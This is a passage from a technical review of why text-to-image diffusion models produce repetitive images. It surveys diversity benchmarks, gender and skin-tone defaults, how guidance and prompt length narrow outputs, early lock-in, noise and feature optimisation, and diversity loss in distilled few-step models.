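Here $p(v)$ is the share of images with answer $v$, and $|V|$ is the number of possible answers. The score is 0 if every image has the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common.

| Model | Average score for a single prompt |
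|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.51 |
| DeepFloyd-M | 0.49 |
| DeepFloyd-L | 0.47 |
| DeepFloyd-XL | 0.46 |
| SDXL | 0.46 |
| SDXL-LCM | 0.45 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.36 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.36 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2B) | 0.34 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.32 |

For an attribute with two possible answers, 0.54 corresponds to a split of about 88 to 12, and 0.32 to about 94 to 6. The distribution of scores has two peaks, so the average describes few individual attributes well. In 49% to 70% of cases, depending on the model, at least 80% of the images shared the same answer. For the prompt "a princess at a children's party", FLUX.1-dev consistently drew a white princess in a dress and tiara, and scored 0.22.

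The absolute scores are hard to interpret, because most real cookies are round and a good model wouldn't draw every shape equally often. The gaps between models are more informative, since every model received the same prompts. GPT-4o's mistakes could make a model look more varied than it is. But on pictures of cakes, its answers matched the human majority 88% of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 91.2% for FLUX.1-dev, and that difference is probably too small to explain the gap between scores of 0.53 and 0.32.

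### Newer versions against older ones

In the table, variety falls with each newer base version of Stable Diffusion. Larger models also tended to be less varied, with a rank correlation of −0.84 on the scores that pool each concept's six prompts. Rassin and colleagues warn against inferring a cause from 12 models with different data and designs, and two comparisons in their table give reason to doubt that size explains much. Stable Diffusion 3 has a smaller denoising network than SDXL (2 billion parameters against about 2.6 billion) but scores far lower for variety. The three DeepFloyd models, which are easier to compare because they belong to one family, differ by only 0.03, although the largest is roughly ten times the size of the smallest.

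How closely a model follows its prompts may matter more. Models whose images more often fitted none of the listed answers, usually because the requested object was missing, also tended to produce more varied images (rank correlation 0.94). The team discarded the images that fitted no answer before scoring, so these failures don't raise the scores directly. But a model that follows prompts loosely could still vary more in the images that show the right object.

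This fits an earlier result. *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (Astolfi, Careil and colleagues, 2024) compared models on how well images match the prompt (consistency), how real they look and how varied they are. It looked for the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without losing on another. Among text-to-image models, the newer ones had gained consistency or realism by giving up diversity. The paper also tested models that receive an image as input. When diversity was measured over all the images together, there was no clear trade-off with consistency, because one group of compression models did well on both. When it was measured for each input separately, the most varied model was again not the most consistent. A model can therefore score well on diversity over a whole test set even if it produces similar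 images for each input.

Newer versions aren't always less varied. In the human comparison in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, five models each made 20 images per prompt, and raters compared random sets of eight. Against each of the other models, Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 were either significantly more varied or not significantly different. The older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 were not significantly more varied than any other model, so Google's newer model had gained variety. Flux 1.1 finished near the top here while FLUX.1-dev came last in the table above, but they are different versions, and the Google DeepMind comparison didn't include any Stable Diffusion models, which were the most varied in the other test.

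Style has followed a similar path to content. *Quantifying Stylistic Convergence in Stable Diffusion Models*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, compares Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL (SDXL) and 3.5 on five sets of prompts with three similarity measures. The early versions had a weak default style, and the later ones had a more recognisable one, especially when the prompt gave little guidance. SDXL's was especially strong, and 3.5's was similar but sometimes milder. Among images that users had shared online, however, those from SDXL-based models varied more in style than those from models based on 1.5. Users write their own prompts and often use customised models, so the shared images reflect what people can get out of a model rather than what it does by default.

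Differences between model families are harder to explain than differences between versions, because even more changes at once. With 100 prompts and 20 seeds each, the average CLIP similarity between images of the same prompt was 0.889 for SDXL and 0.934 for PixArt-α, another open diffusion model. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found a similar difference with a later PixArt model, PixArt-Σ. When models generated images from the captions of MS-COCO, a standard photograph collection, SDXL came closest to the variety of the real photographs and PixArt-Σ had the largest gap. No model matched the photographs' variety at any sample size.

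The same paper also tested older models that take a category such as "dog" instead of a caption. At 20,000 images, the real photographs scored 54.15, and two diffusion models scored 49.95 and 47.86. A third diffusion model, ADM, scored only 22.47, and a GAN called BigGAN scored 17.04. The reputation of diffusion models for avoiding mode collapse therefore holds for only some of them.

*GeoDiv* (2026) uses prompts of the form "a photo of a house in Japan", with different objects and countries. It scores how varied the object and its background are, and how wealthy and well maintained the scene looks. Real photographs were again the most varied, and FLUX.1's images were the least. The ranking of models stabilized at about 100 images per prompt, so rankings based on 10 or 20 images may be unreliable when the gaps between models are small.

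### Systems current in 2026

Most of the version comparisons stop at models from 2024. Newer systems have more measurements than they did a year ago, but these are narrower.

OpenAI's GPT Image 2 produced the least varied images of three hosted systems that Triaridis and colleagues tested with plain captions. They used enough captions to show that this low variety is not limited to one odd prompt, but their results provide little information about particular kinds of prompt.

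*T-DIG* reports results for plain repeated sampling from open models, which it uses as a baseline for its own method. Its 58 participants wrote the prompts and named the attribute they wanted to vary, which makes the test unusually practical. The diversity score is a Vendi score rescaled to run from 0 for identical images to 1 for unrelated ones. Prompt match is a model's estimate of the probability that an image shows what the prompt describes.

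| Model | Diversity in the requested attribute | Diversity with DreamSim | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.124 | 0.194 | 0.889 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.202 | 0.315 | 0.831 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.211 | 0.364 | 0.801 |

Among these three models, the better the images match the prompt, the less they vary. That is too few models to establish a trade-off, but Astolfi and colleagues found the same pattern in older systems.

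There is less evidence on Google's current image models. *VIF-Bench* (2026) compares repeated outputs from GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. Each request contains reference images as well as text, so the outputs should be alike. With two visual instructions, the mean CLIP distance was 0.042 for GPT-Image-1.5 and 0.142 for Nano Banana Pro. GPT-Image-1.5 also had the lower distance with one, three and four instructions. Higher distances often came with worse images. When the number of instructions rose from three to four, GPT-Image-1.5's distance rose from 0.079 to 0.124 and its quality score fell from 8.49 to 6.03. Some of the extra variety is therefore probably error, and the test can't establish which system varies more when given only text.

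*Steering Generative Models for Accessibility* shows four Nano Banana Pro images for the prompt "A pictogram of the skyline of New York City at night". They differ clearly in background, lettering and perspective. Four images of one subject don't tell us much about the model, but they do show that it doesn't produce the same picture every time for this prompt.

### When the prompt says only "a person"

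Tests of one attribute can cover far more prompts, because software only has to label one thing in each image. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tested 3,217 prompts that didn't mention gender, covering 1,405 activities (such as mowing the lawn), 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. Five open models from the FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 families each made 200 images per prompt, 40 for each of five wordings that began with phrases like "a person", "someone" or "a colleague". Software detected the people and labelled their apparent gender. The team dropped images with no identifiable person or with both men and women, which left 2,293,295 of about 3.2 million.

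Many prompts produced almost only men. Women appeared in about 3% of the remaining images for mowing, 2% for football and 8% for car maintenance, but in about 88% for baby care and 85% for crafts. Prompts that named a place produced far more men than women overall, with schools (about 68% women) among the few exceptions.

If the share of women is $p$, two random images for a prompt differ in gender with probability $2p(1-p)$. This probability is 50% when the split is even, 21% for baby care and 6% for mowing. A user who asks for four pictures of someone mowing a lawn will see four men about 89% of the time.

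Even this much repetition isn't the same as prompt-specific collapse, since the men could differ in age, clothes, setting and everything else. Some of it is also correct, because the activities with the fewest women include a group about parents and sons, and those prompts contain the word "son". For the other activities, real-life proportions are one possible baseline, but they don't always justify the result. Only about 9% of the gaming images showed women, although Girrbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that the mostly male gamer is more stereotype than fact. The five models gave similar ratios overall, which suggests that they share a cause, but repeated sampling can't identify it. The models also come from only two families, so their results aren't five independent pieces of evidence.

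Commercial systems differ in the gender they default to. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) made 400 images from each of four near-identical prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", with the January 2026 versions of GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. More than 96% of the images from both systems showed white people, but GPT drew mostly men and Gemini drew mostly women. Both systems are hosted, so a hidden prompt rewriter could have contributed to either result.

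A model's images can also vary little in one attribute and widely in another. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, tested Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. They used 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, and generated 100 images per prompt from each model. Stable Diffusion had the widest range of skin tones but also the highest average CLIP similarity, at 0.614, compared with 0.592 for Imagen and 0.500 for Flux. Imagen had the narrowest range of skin tones, and the software classified only 172 of its 15,000 images as showing a Black person. The high similarity scores are partly due to the prompts, which all specified a standard ID photo with a neutral expression and a clean background. Skin tone is better evidence of how little a model varies, because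 the prompts didn't specify it.

### Longer prompts

Tang and colleagues found that longer prompts tend to give more similar pictures, but the link was modest. Ruan and colleagues looked for the same link in much longer prompts, using a language model to write 1,000 prompts of 250 to 450 words describing the content, layout and style of scenes from 25 photographic themes. Each image model drew six images per prompt. For a sample of the prompts, they also tested versions cut to the first one, three, five or seven sentences. The Vendi score fell as the prompts got longer, quickly at first and then more slowly.

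To describe this curve, they assume that each extra word still narrows the results but by less than the word before it. If diversity falls in proportion to the total narrowing, then at length $\ell$ it is

$$D(\ell) = D_0 - \alpha \log\left(1 + \frac{\ell}{\ell_0}\right)$$

where $D_0$ is the diversity for very short prompts, $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls, and $\ell_0$ is a small constant. For prompts much longer than $\ell_0$, each doubling of the length costs about the same amount of diversity, so going from 200 to 400 words costs about as much as going from 100 to 200. The formula summarises the observed shape and doesn't explain it. Length also isn't the only thing that changes between versions, because later sentences may cover different things from the opening ones, such as lighting or style.

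All eight models in the paper scored low with the full prompts, on a scale with a maximum of 6. Prompt match is the average result of yes-or-no questions about each image.

| Model | Type | Vendi score (DINOv3) | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Flow | 1.32 | 86.6 |
| CogView4 | Flow | 1.50 | 80.4 |
| Show-o2 | Autoregressive | 1.56 | 81.1 |
| BLIP3o-NEXT | Autoregressive | 1.59 | 80.4 |
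| Flux.1-Krea-Dev | Flow | 1.71 | 83.9 |
| NextStep-1 | Autoregressive | 1.88 | 82.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Flow | 1.92 | 76.2 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | Autoregressive | 2.11 | 75.6 |

Ruan and colleagues conclude that autoregressive models are consistently more varied, and suggest this is because they make a new random choice for each part of the image. The scores don't really support "consistently", since the autoregressive models Show-o2 and BLIP3o-NEXT are less varied than Flux.1-Krea-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The two most varied autoregressive models also ran at lower resolution than the rest. Qwen-Image is again the least varied model and the one that best matches its prompts.

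Much of this narrowing is correct. One of the prompts describes a vintage motorcycle with an emerald green tank and a worn leather seat, parked on a gravel path among oak trees in early morning light and seen from a slightly raised three-quarter angle. Six images that follow this prompt should all share these details.

To separate correct narrowing from collapse, it helps to split an image into the attributes $S$ that the text describes and the remaining attributes $U$:

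$$H(X \mid c) = H(S \mid c) + H(U \mid S, c)$$

A longer prompt moves attributes from $U$ to $S$, which should fix them. The attributes that remain in $U$ should vary less only to the extent that the new details make some options less plausible. In the silk-gown example, hairstyles stopped varying, which is more narrowing than the text required.

Measuring that excess would require counting an attribute that neither the short nor the long prompt mentions, preferably against a baseline of real photographs that fit the long prompt. The Vendi scores cover the whole image, so they combine requested and unrequested narrowing. Ruan and colleagues give example pictures of the unrequested kind but no count, so the excess looks real but its size is unknown.

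Their proposed remedy, PromptMoG, gives some indirect evidence. It works on the prompt's embedding and leaves the model's weights alone:

1. The text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding as usual.
2. The method places 50 points around that embedding, all at the same distance from it and equally far from each other.
3. For each image, it picks one of the points at random and adds a little noise.
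4. The model generates the image from this shifted embedding in the normal way.

If the text had fixed the whole image, these shifts could add variety only by contradicting it. On Flux.1-Krea-Dev, the Vendi score rose from 1.71 to 1.86 while prompt match fell from 83.9 to 82.3. On Qwen-Image, the score rose from 1.32 to 1.49 and prompt match fell from 86.6 to 84.8. In a small test with 15 people and 24 prompts, participants preferred the new sets for variety more than 80% of the time. So the models could probably have varied their images more without contradicting the text. But prompt match fell on all four flow models, and part of the gain may come from details the models got wrong.

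The method had a much larger effect on short captions. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 and captions from MS-COCO, it lowered the similarity between images of the same prompt from 80.4 to 64.1 on a scale of 100, and CLIP's measure of prompt match rose slightly. The comparison is loose because the model and the measure are different, but short captions do leave far more of the image unspecified. With the motorcycle prompt on Qwen-Image, the images stayed much alike even with the shifted embeddings.

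Detailed prompts can nevertheless increase variety across a collection of images. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), which tests generated images as training data for image classifiers, reports that newer models need very detailed prompts to produce useful data. Each image gets its own detailed caption instead of a bare class name such as "dog", and the images vary because the captions differ. Someone who wants twenty different dogs from a repetitive model may therefore do better with twenty detailed prompts than with twenty seeds of a single prompt of any length.

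## Changing the sampler: when and why seeds stop mattering

Experiments on a single model can separate causes that are hard to tell apart when comparing different models. Researchers keep the weights (the numbers the network learned in training) fixed and change one part of the generation process. If the outputs become more varied, that part was contributing to the repetition. Researchers have tried this with the guidance setting, the starting noise, the network's internal features and the first denoising step. Most of them wanted a remedy more than an explanation, but their results are also evidence about the causes.

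### What guidance favours

Guidance is the obvious suspect, because it deliberately gives up some variety for a closer fit to the prompt. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* traces it to Dhariwal and Nichol, who trained a separate classifier on noisy pictures and used it to push each step towards a label. Ho and Salimans later found a way to do without the classifier, hence the name classifier-free guidance. As *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) explains, the trainer removes the caption from some examples at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt $c$ and with no prompt, written $\varnothing$. The sampler then combines the two predictions at every step:

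$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction. A guidance strength of $w = 1$ gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and larger values exaggerate the difference. Some papers report $s = w - 1$ instead, so 6.5 in one paper can be the same setting as 7.5 in another.

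Each noise prediction also gives a direction in which the array becomes more probable. In mathematical terms, it is proportional to the gradient of a log-probability, with the sign reversed. Multiplying the gradient of a logarithm by $w$ amounts to raising the probability to the power $w$, and Bayes' rule turns the bracket into a statement about how well the picture fits the prompt. Guidance therefore acts roughly as if the sampler drew pictures in proportion to

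$$p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^w$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common the picture is overall, and $p(c \mid x)$ is how likely the prompt is as a description of it.

Suppose two equally common pictures both fit the prompt well, but one fits slightly better, by a ratio of 1.5 to 1. With $w = 1$ they appear 60% and 40% of the time. With $w = 7.5$ the ratio becomes $1.5^{7.5}$, or about 21 to 1, so they appear about 95% and 5% of the time. Someone who generates four pictures would get four of the same kind in 16% of cases with $w = 1$ and in 83% with $w = 7.5$.

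The formula also suggests that guidance should favour pictures that unmistakably show what the prompt names, even over more common ones. Fit counts 7.5 times over and commonness only once, so the better-fitting picture would still be favoured by about 2 to 1 even if it were ten times rarer than the other. For "a city", a skyline probably has the advantage over a quiet side street, which people might caption in many other ways. This is only a prediction from an approximate formula.

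### Why real samplers depart from the formula

The formula describes finished pictures, but the sampler applies guidance to noisy ones. *What does guidance do?* (2024) explains that this produces a different distribution, and cites a simple example from Bradley and Nakkiran in which guided sampling provably does not produce the formula's distribution.

The same two pictures show where the mismatch comes from. An array can be so noisy that it could equally well become either of them. To follow the formula, the sampler would have to give this array the average of $1.5^{7.5}$ and $1^{7.5}$, about 11. But the network's predictions at that noise level reflect only the average fit, 1.25, and $1.25^{7.5}$ is about 5.3. Errors like this change the direction of the early steps, so the 21 to 1 ratio indicates the tendency but isn't a forecast.

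Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solve a simplified case exactly. In their model, the pictures for a prompt form several clusters at equal distances from a centre, and the pictures made with no prompt form a single broad cloud. They chose this because real models draw much worse without a prompt than with one. Guidance then has two effects:

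- It stretches whatever is distinctive about each cluster by a factor of $w$.
- It concentrates the results around one particular picture, the one that would come from starting with an array of zeros instead of noise.

The second effect arises because the stretched process needs starting noise with variance $w$, but the sampler still supplies noise with variance 1. At $w = 7.5$ the noise has only about 37% of the spread it needs, so all the seeds start too close to zero. In this model, even strong guidance can't reduce all the outputs to a single picture. Pfrommer and colleagues found both effects in large pretrained image models, where the collapse was also limited.

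### How much variety returns when guidance falls

Kwon and colleagues generated ten pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and SANA 1.5, both at default guidance and at a guidance strength of 2. The prompts were 1,000 ImageNet labels and 500 MS-COCO captions. Recall is the share of real pictures that have a generated picture close to them in embedding space. Lower guidance raised recall in all six combinations of model and prompt set, and raised the Vendi score in five. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 with ImageNet labels, recall rose from 26% to 51% and the Vendi score from 1.71 to 2.05. The match with the prompt fell slightly in all six combinations.

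So guidance suppresses variety, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ten pictures at the low guidance setting still had only about as much variety as two distinct ones.

In another table in the same paper, however, the Vendi score on Stable Diffusion 3 rose from 2.54 at a guidance strength of 3 to 4.19 at a strength of 10, even though the paper describes strong guidance as reducing diversity. Recall stayed between 1.5% and 5.2% throughout. The stretching effect could explain the higher score, since exaggerated features would move the pictures apart without covering more of the range of real images. Distortion could also explain it, as *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) mentions oversaturated colours as a side effect of strong guidance. Either way, the Vendi score alone is not a reliable measure of how guidance affects variety.

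### Early lock-in

In newer models the denoising network is a transformer, which divides the picture into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called features. Kwon and colleagues averaged these features over all the patches. This average is called the DC component, a term from electronics, because it does not vary across space. They compared it across 100 seeds per prompt on Stable Diffusion 3.

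| Denoising steps | Similarity of the average across seeds | Its share of feature energy | Effect of weakening it (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.975 | 51% | 0.717 |
| 12–16 | 0.893 | 30% | 0.113 |
| 24–27 | 0.756 | 30% | 0.095 |

During the first steps, when the overall layout forms, the average is nearly the same for every seed and makes up about half of the signal. The last column gives the distance between the original picture and the one produced by weakening the average during those steps. Changes to the first five steps had by far the largest effect.

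The paper attributes this to how the model is trained. At the first step the array is almost pure noise, so it could correspond to many different pictures. Training penalises squared error, which is lowest on average when the model predicts the mean of those pictures. If half of the training pictures for a caption have the dog on the left and half have it on the right, the best first guess is a blur with a faint dog on each side. That guess depends on the prompt and hardly at all on the seed. The early steps therefore move every seed towards the same blur, and the layout has settled by the time the seed could matter more. Kwon and colleagues call this early lock-in.

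The similarity alone is not evidence of collapse, because a perfect model's first prediction would also be the average of all suitable pictures, whatever the seed. Small differences between seeds would then grow in later steps, so the model would still produce the full range of pictures. It is more informative to look at what happens when the average changes.

The remedy, called DAVE, splits the features $h$ into their average $\mu$ and the remainder, and shrinks only the average:

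$$\hat h = \alpha\mu + (h - \mu)$$

The recommended $\alpha$ is between 0.2 and 0.5, and the change applies to chosen layers during the first 15% to 20% of the process. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 with ImageNet labels, the Vendi score rose from 1.71 to 2.33 and recall from 26% to 65%, a bigger gain than lower guidance gave. On the same labels, the Vendi score rose from 1.88 to 2.26 for FLUX.1-dev and from 1.59 to 2.20 for SANA 1.5. The change also slightly reduced prompt match on Stable Diffusion 3.5 (CLIP score 0.295 to 0.290) and lowered precision, the share of generated pictures that lie close to real ones, from 86% to 81%.

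DAVE also raised the Vendi score from 1.51 to 2.01 on the most complex group of prompts in PartiPrompts, a standard test set, while the CLIP score fell from 0.321 to 0.311. Some of the narrowing under detailed prompts is therefore probably avoidable, as PromptMoG's results also suggested.

These results make it very likely that the early steps decide most of the variety, but they are less convincing evidence that the average is the reason. Any early change has more steps in which to grow, so one would expect many kinds of disturbance to have a large effect at the start. Strengthening the average instead of weakening it hardly changed the pictures. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the average had already fixed the structure, but one would expect the same result if DAVE worked mainly by disturbing the features. At a guidance strength of 3 on Stable Diffusion 3, DAVE lowered the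 Vendi score from 2.54 to 2.31, although it raised recall from 5% to 17%.

### Choosing better noise

Another approach leaves the network's calculations alone and changes what goes into them. If most random noises lead to the same picture, a deliberate search may find noises that lead elsewhere. Harrington and colleagues do this as follows:

1. They draw four random noises for a prompt and generate a picture from each.
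2. They score the set for variety using DINOv2 embeddings, and score each picture with HPSv2, a reward model trained on human choices.
3. By working backwards through the frozen network, they calculate how a small change in each noise would alter these scores, and adjust the noises accordingly.
4. They repeat this until the set is varied enough or the time budget runs out. A penalty keeps the overall size of each noise close to that of ordinary noise.

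On SDXL-Turbo the Vendi score for four pictures rose from 2.0 to the maximum of 4.0, and on FLUX.1 [schnell] it rose from 2.01 to 2.75. The procedure optimises something very close to the Vendi score, so DreamSim distance, which it did not target, is a fairer test of diversity. DreamSim distance also rose substantially, from 0.26 to 0.46 on SDXL-Turbo and from 0.31 to 0.45 on FLUX.1 [schnell]. HPSv2 rose slightly on SDXL-Turbo (0.284 to 0.292) and fell slightly on FLUX.1 [schnell] (0.304 to 0.293), but the procedure optimises that score too, so it is weak evidence that quality held up.

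The team also found that most of the change in the noise was in the lowest third of its frequencies. Low frequencies are broad variations across the array, and high frequencies are fine grain. The team then drew fresh pink noise, in which low frequencies are slightly stronger, and generated pictures without optimisation. The Vendi score rose from 2.00 to 2.14 on SDXL-Turbo and from 2.01 to 2.21 on FLUX.1 [schnell]. These gains are small, but the method needs almost no extra computation. The result also fits the idea that variety depends on broad structure that forms early.

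*Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies this observation in a method that adjusts only the low frequencies of the noise and keeps their total size fixed. Ordinary Gaussian noise is equally probable in every direction, so an adjusted array of the same size is exactly as probable as the original. In the paper's example, a picture of a bird, one step that changed every frequency did more damage than one that changed only the low frequencies.

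Kim, Um and Ye (2025), in *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization*, save time by not generating finished pictures during the search. The network predicts the final picture from each noise in one step. The method then adjusts the noises so that each prediction moves away from the others in the batch but stays close to its original version. The second constraint is meant to keep the pictures coherent.

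With three to five pictures per prompt, the Vendi score rose from 4.69 to 4.79 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2.84 to 2.90 on SDXL and from 4.22 to 4.26 on Stable Diffusion 3. PickScore, another reward model, fell slightly on all three. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had little room to improve, since its score was already close to 5. Stable Diffusion 3 had the most similar pictures of the three and benefited least from contrastive optimisation, which reduced their average similarity only from 0.303 to 0.291, compared with a drop from 0.217 to 0.162 on SDXL.

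### Pushing the features apart

*Don't Settle at the Mode!* also works with the network's internal features, this time in FLUX.1-dev. In a first experiment, adding random noise to these features midway through generation made the pictures more varied, with mild artefacts. Adding noise to the picture array itself mostly damaged the pictures.

Their remedy, feature self-guidance, replaces the random noise with deliberate changes to the network's features. During the first fifth of the process, it makes thirty small adjustments at the second of the network's 57 blocks to reduce the similarity between the features of the eight pictures in a batch. It then passes the adjusted features through the same block again and blends the output with them, which brings them back towards values that the rest of the network can handle.

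The same study compares this with other remedies on one model, using short prompts about objects.

| Method | What it changes | Vendi score (maximum 8) | DreamSim distance | Prompt match (CLIP) | Latency (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | Nothing | 2.77 | 0.27 | 32.43 | 1.59 |
| Interval guidance | Which steps use guidance | 2.88 | 0.28 | 32.46 | 1.59 |
| Contrastive noise optimisation | Starting noise | 3.46 | 0.39 | 31.97 | 1.75 |
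| Feature self-guidance | Internal features | 3.57 | 0.40 | 32.05 | 1.70 |
| Group Inference | Which candidates survive | 3.61 | 0.37 | 32.37 | 4.55 |

Group Inference starts with 128 candidate images, drops the less suitable ones during generation, and keeps the eight that best combine variety with prompt match. It takes much longer than the other methods but barely reduces how well the images match the prompt.

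Limiting guidance to some of the steps added very little variety here, while changing the noise or the features added much more. The top three methods are too close to rank, especially as the comparison comes from the team behind one of them. Contrastive noise optimisation did far better here than in its own paper, though this comparison used a different model and larger sets. None of the methods comes close to producing eight distinct pictures. For most uses, raising the effective number of pictures by about 0.8 is still well worth a tenth of a second.

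The method also can't help someone who requests one picture at a time, because it works by comparing pictures in a batch. DAVE treats each picture separately, so it works for single requests too.

### Why few-step models lose variety

Seeds matter least in distilled models, which also allow the cleanest experiments. A distilled model (the student) takes perhaps four steps where the model it learned from (the teacher) takes 28 or 50. Researchers can run both from the same noise and see where they diverge.

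Part of the loss comes from what the student learns to optimise. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, describe the goal of one popular method, distribution matching distillation, as minimising

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{student}} \,\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}) = \sum_x p_{\text{student}}(x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(x)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(x)}$$

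This quantity, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, is an average over pictures the *student* makes. A picture the student never makes adds nothing to the average, however often the teacher makes it.

Suppose the teacher draws pictures A and B half the time each, and draws a muddled mixture of them once in a million tries. A student that always draws A has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69. A second student that draws A and B 45% of the time each, and the muddle the remaining 10%, has a loss of about 1.06. The first student has the lower loss even though it never draws B. With only four steps, it is hard to turn every noise into a clean picture of either A or B, so dropping B can lower the loss. The adversarial method behind SDXL-Turbo uses a different loss, but it also gives the student feedback on the pictures it produces.

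Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, looked at when the loss appears. At each step, they used the network's current noise estimate to predict the finished picture. Distilled versions of SDXL had most of their final composition after a single step, while the original model needed about 30% of its steps.

They then used the original SDXL for the first step and a distilled version for the rest. For each of five prompts, they generated 100 images and measured the average DreamSim distance between the images.

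| Prompt | Distilled | Original first step, then distilled | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futuristic city | 0.198 | 0.283 | 0.237 |
| Cute puppy | 0.199 | 0.265 | 0.233 |
| Sunset beach | 0.271 | 0.373 | 0.396 |
| Van Gogh art | 0.305 | 0.366 | 0.337 |
| Person | 0.347 | 0.461 | 0.484 |
| Average | 0.264 | 0.350 | 0.337 |

One borrowed step was enough to restore the variety, and generation still took 0.64 seconds instead of 9.22. Prompt match also improved slightly. "Futuristic city" was narrowly the least varied prompt on the distilled model, and the puppy images were about equally repetitive on both models. Five prompts are too few to show that futuristic cities are a special case.

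However, the mixed procedure changes two things. It worked best when the original model ran the first step with guidance near zero, so the procedure removed guidance from that step as well as distillation. The reduced guidance may be why it produced more variety than the original model on three of the five prompts. In a simpler test without the original model, Gandikota and Bau skipped the distilled model's first step and ran only the other three. Variety also rose, though quality fell somewhat, so the first step was evidently restricting the later ones.

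Later work has confirmed that this step matters in newer models. Tang, Wang and colleagues took a four-step student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and replaced its first step with the teacher's steps over the same interval. The average distance between image embeddings from DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2, rose from 0.214 to 0.312, and variety increased on 98 of 100 prompts. Replacing the first step alone gave 91% of the possible gain, so replacing more steps added little.

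The result of 0.312 is higher than the full teacher's 0.269. Repair alone can't explain this, because a repaired student would only match its teacher. Guidance is again one likely factor, since the teacher used it at a strength of 7 and the student did not use it directly.

Using the teacher for some steps is slow, so the team built a faster correction called ReSeed. During the student's first step, it adds 72,192 numbers to the internal features, about 0.004% of the model's weight count. Training adjusts only these numbers, which then stay fixed, so that the first step ends closer to where the teacher would be at that point. Variety rose from 0.214 to 0.294. Prompt match fell a little (CLIP score 0.344 to 0.340), and scores from two reward models fell by 0.7% and 1.5%. On a four-step student of FLUX.1-dev, ReSeed raised variety from 0.158 to 0.234, closing about 90% of the gap to the teacher,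 and prompt match rose slightly.

Stronger teacher guidance also reduced the student's variety, which fell from 0.313 to 0.287 when the team trained the correction on a teacher with guidance at 10 instead of 1. Guidance in the teacher can therefore reduce a student's variety even when the student runs without guidance.

Developers can also protect the first step during distillation. In *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) train the first step to predict a target taken from the teacher and use the usual distribution-matching loss only for the later steps. In tests by Tang, Wang and colleagues, this raised variety to 0.282 on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium but lowered prompt match from 0.344 to 0.328. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it raised variety from 0.236 to 0.325 with a much smaller drop in prompt match.

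### Where a remedy works and where the problem began

A remedy can work without changing the part that caused the problem. Changes to guidance, noise, features and the first step all restore some variety, and so does shifting the prompt's embedding, as PromptMoG does. It is unlikely that each of these is a separate cause of the repetition. A simpler explanation is that the early steps are sensitive, and almost anything that separates the seeds at that stage gives the later steps different layouts to complete. If so, the success of DAVE or feature self-guidance mostly shows where variety can enter the process.

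The evidence that distillation reduces variety is stronger, because the student can be compared with its teacher. Both come from the same starting model, the student's outputs vary less, and replacing one step removes most of the difference. But this explains only the variety lost in distillation. Models that use the full number of sampling steps, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, also repeat themselves.

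The experiments are much more conclusive about what the models still contain. If good alternative pictures appear while the weights stay fixed, training had not erased them. ReSeed adds the same numbers for every prompt and seed. Those numbers can't store a second couch or a different face, so the variety has to come from the student's own weights and the noise. Gandikota and Bau took small add-ons trained on the original SDXL to control age, smiles or art styles, and attached them to distilled versions without retraining. Most worked about as well, which suggests that the distilled models still represent these concepts in much the same way.

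Group Inference is even more direct evidence, since it uses ordinary noise and an unaltered network. The varied pictures it selects were already among the model's normal results, but they were rare. If a scene has a 1% chance of appearing in each picture, a user who makes four pictures has about a 4% chance of seeing it, while a search through 128 candidates has about a 72% chance of finding it. A user who makes only a few pictures therefore usually can't tell whether a scene is rare or the model can no longer produce it.

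A model may never have learned the full range of suitable pictures, and no change to the sampler can recover what it didn't learn. Even with DAVE, about a third of the real ImageNet pictures had nothing close to them among those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. These experiments also don't explain why the weights make one picture so much more likely than the others, which depends on the pictures and captions in the training data and on any later tuning.

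## Training data: copied pictures and conventional depictions

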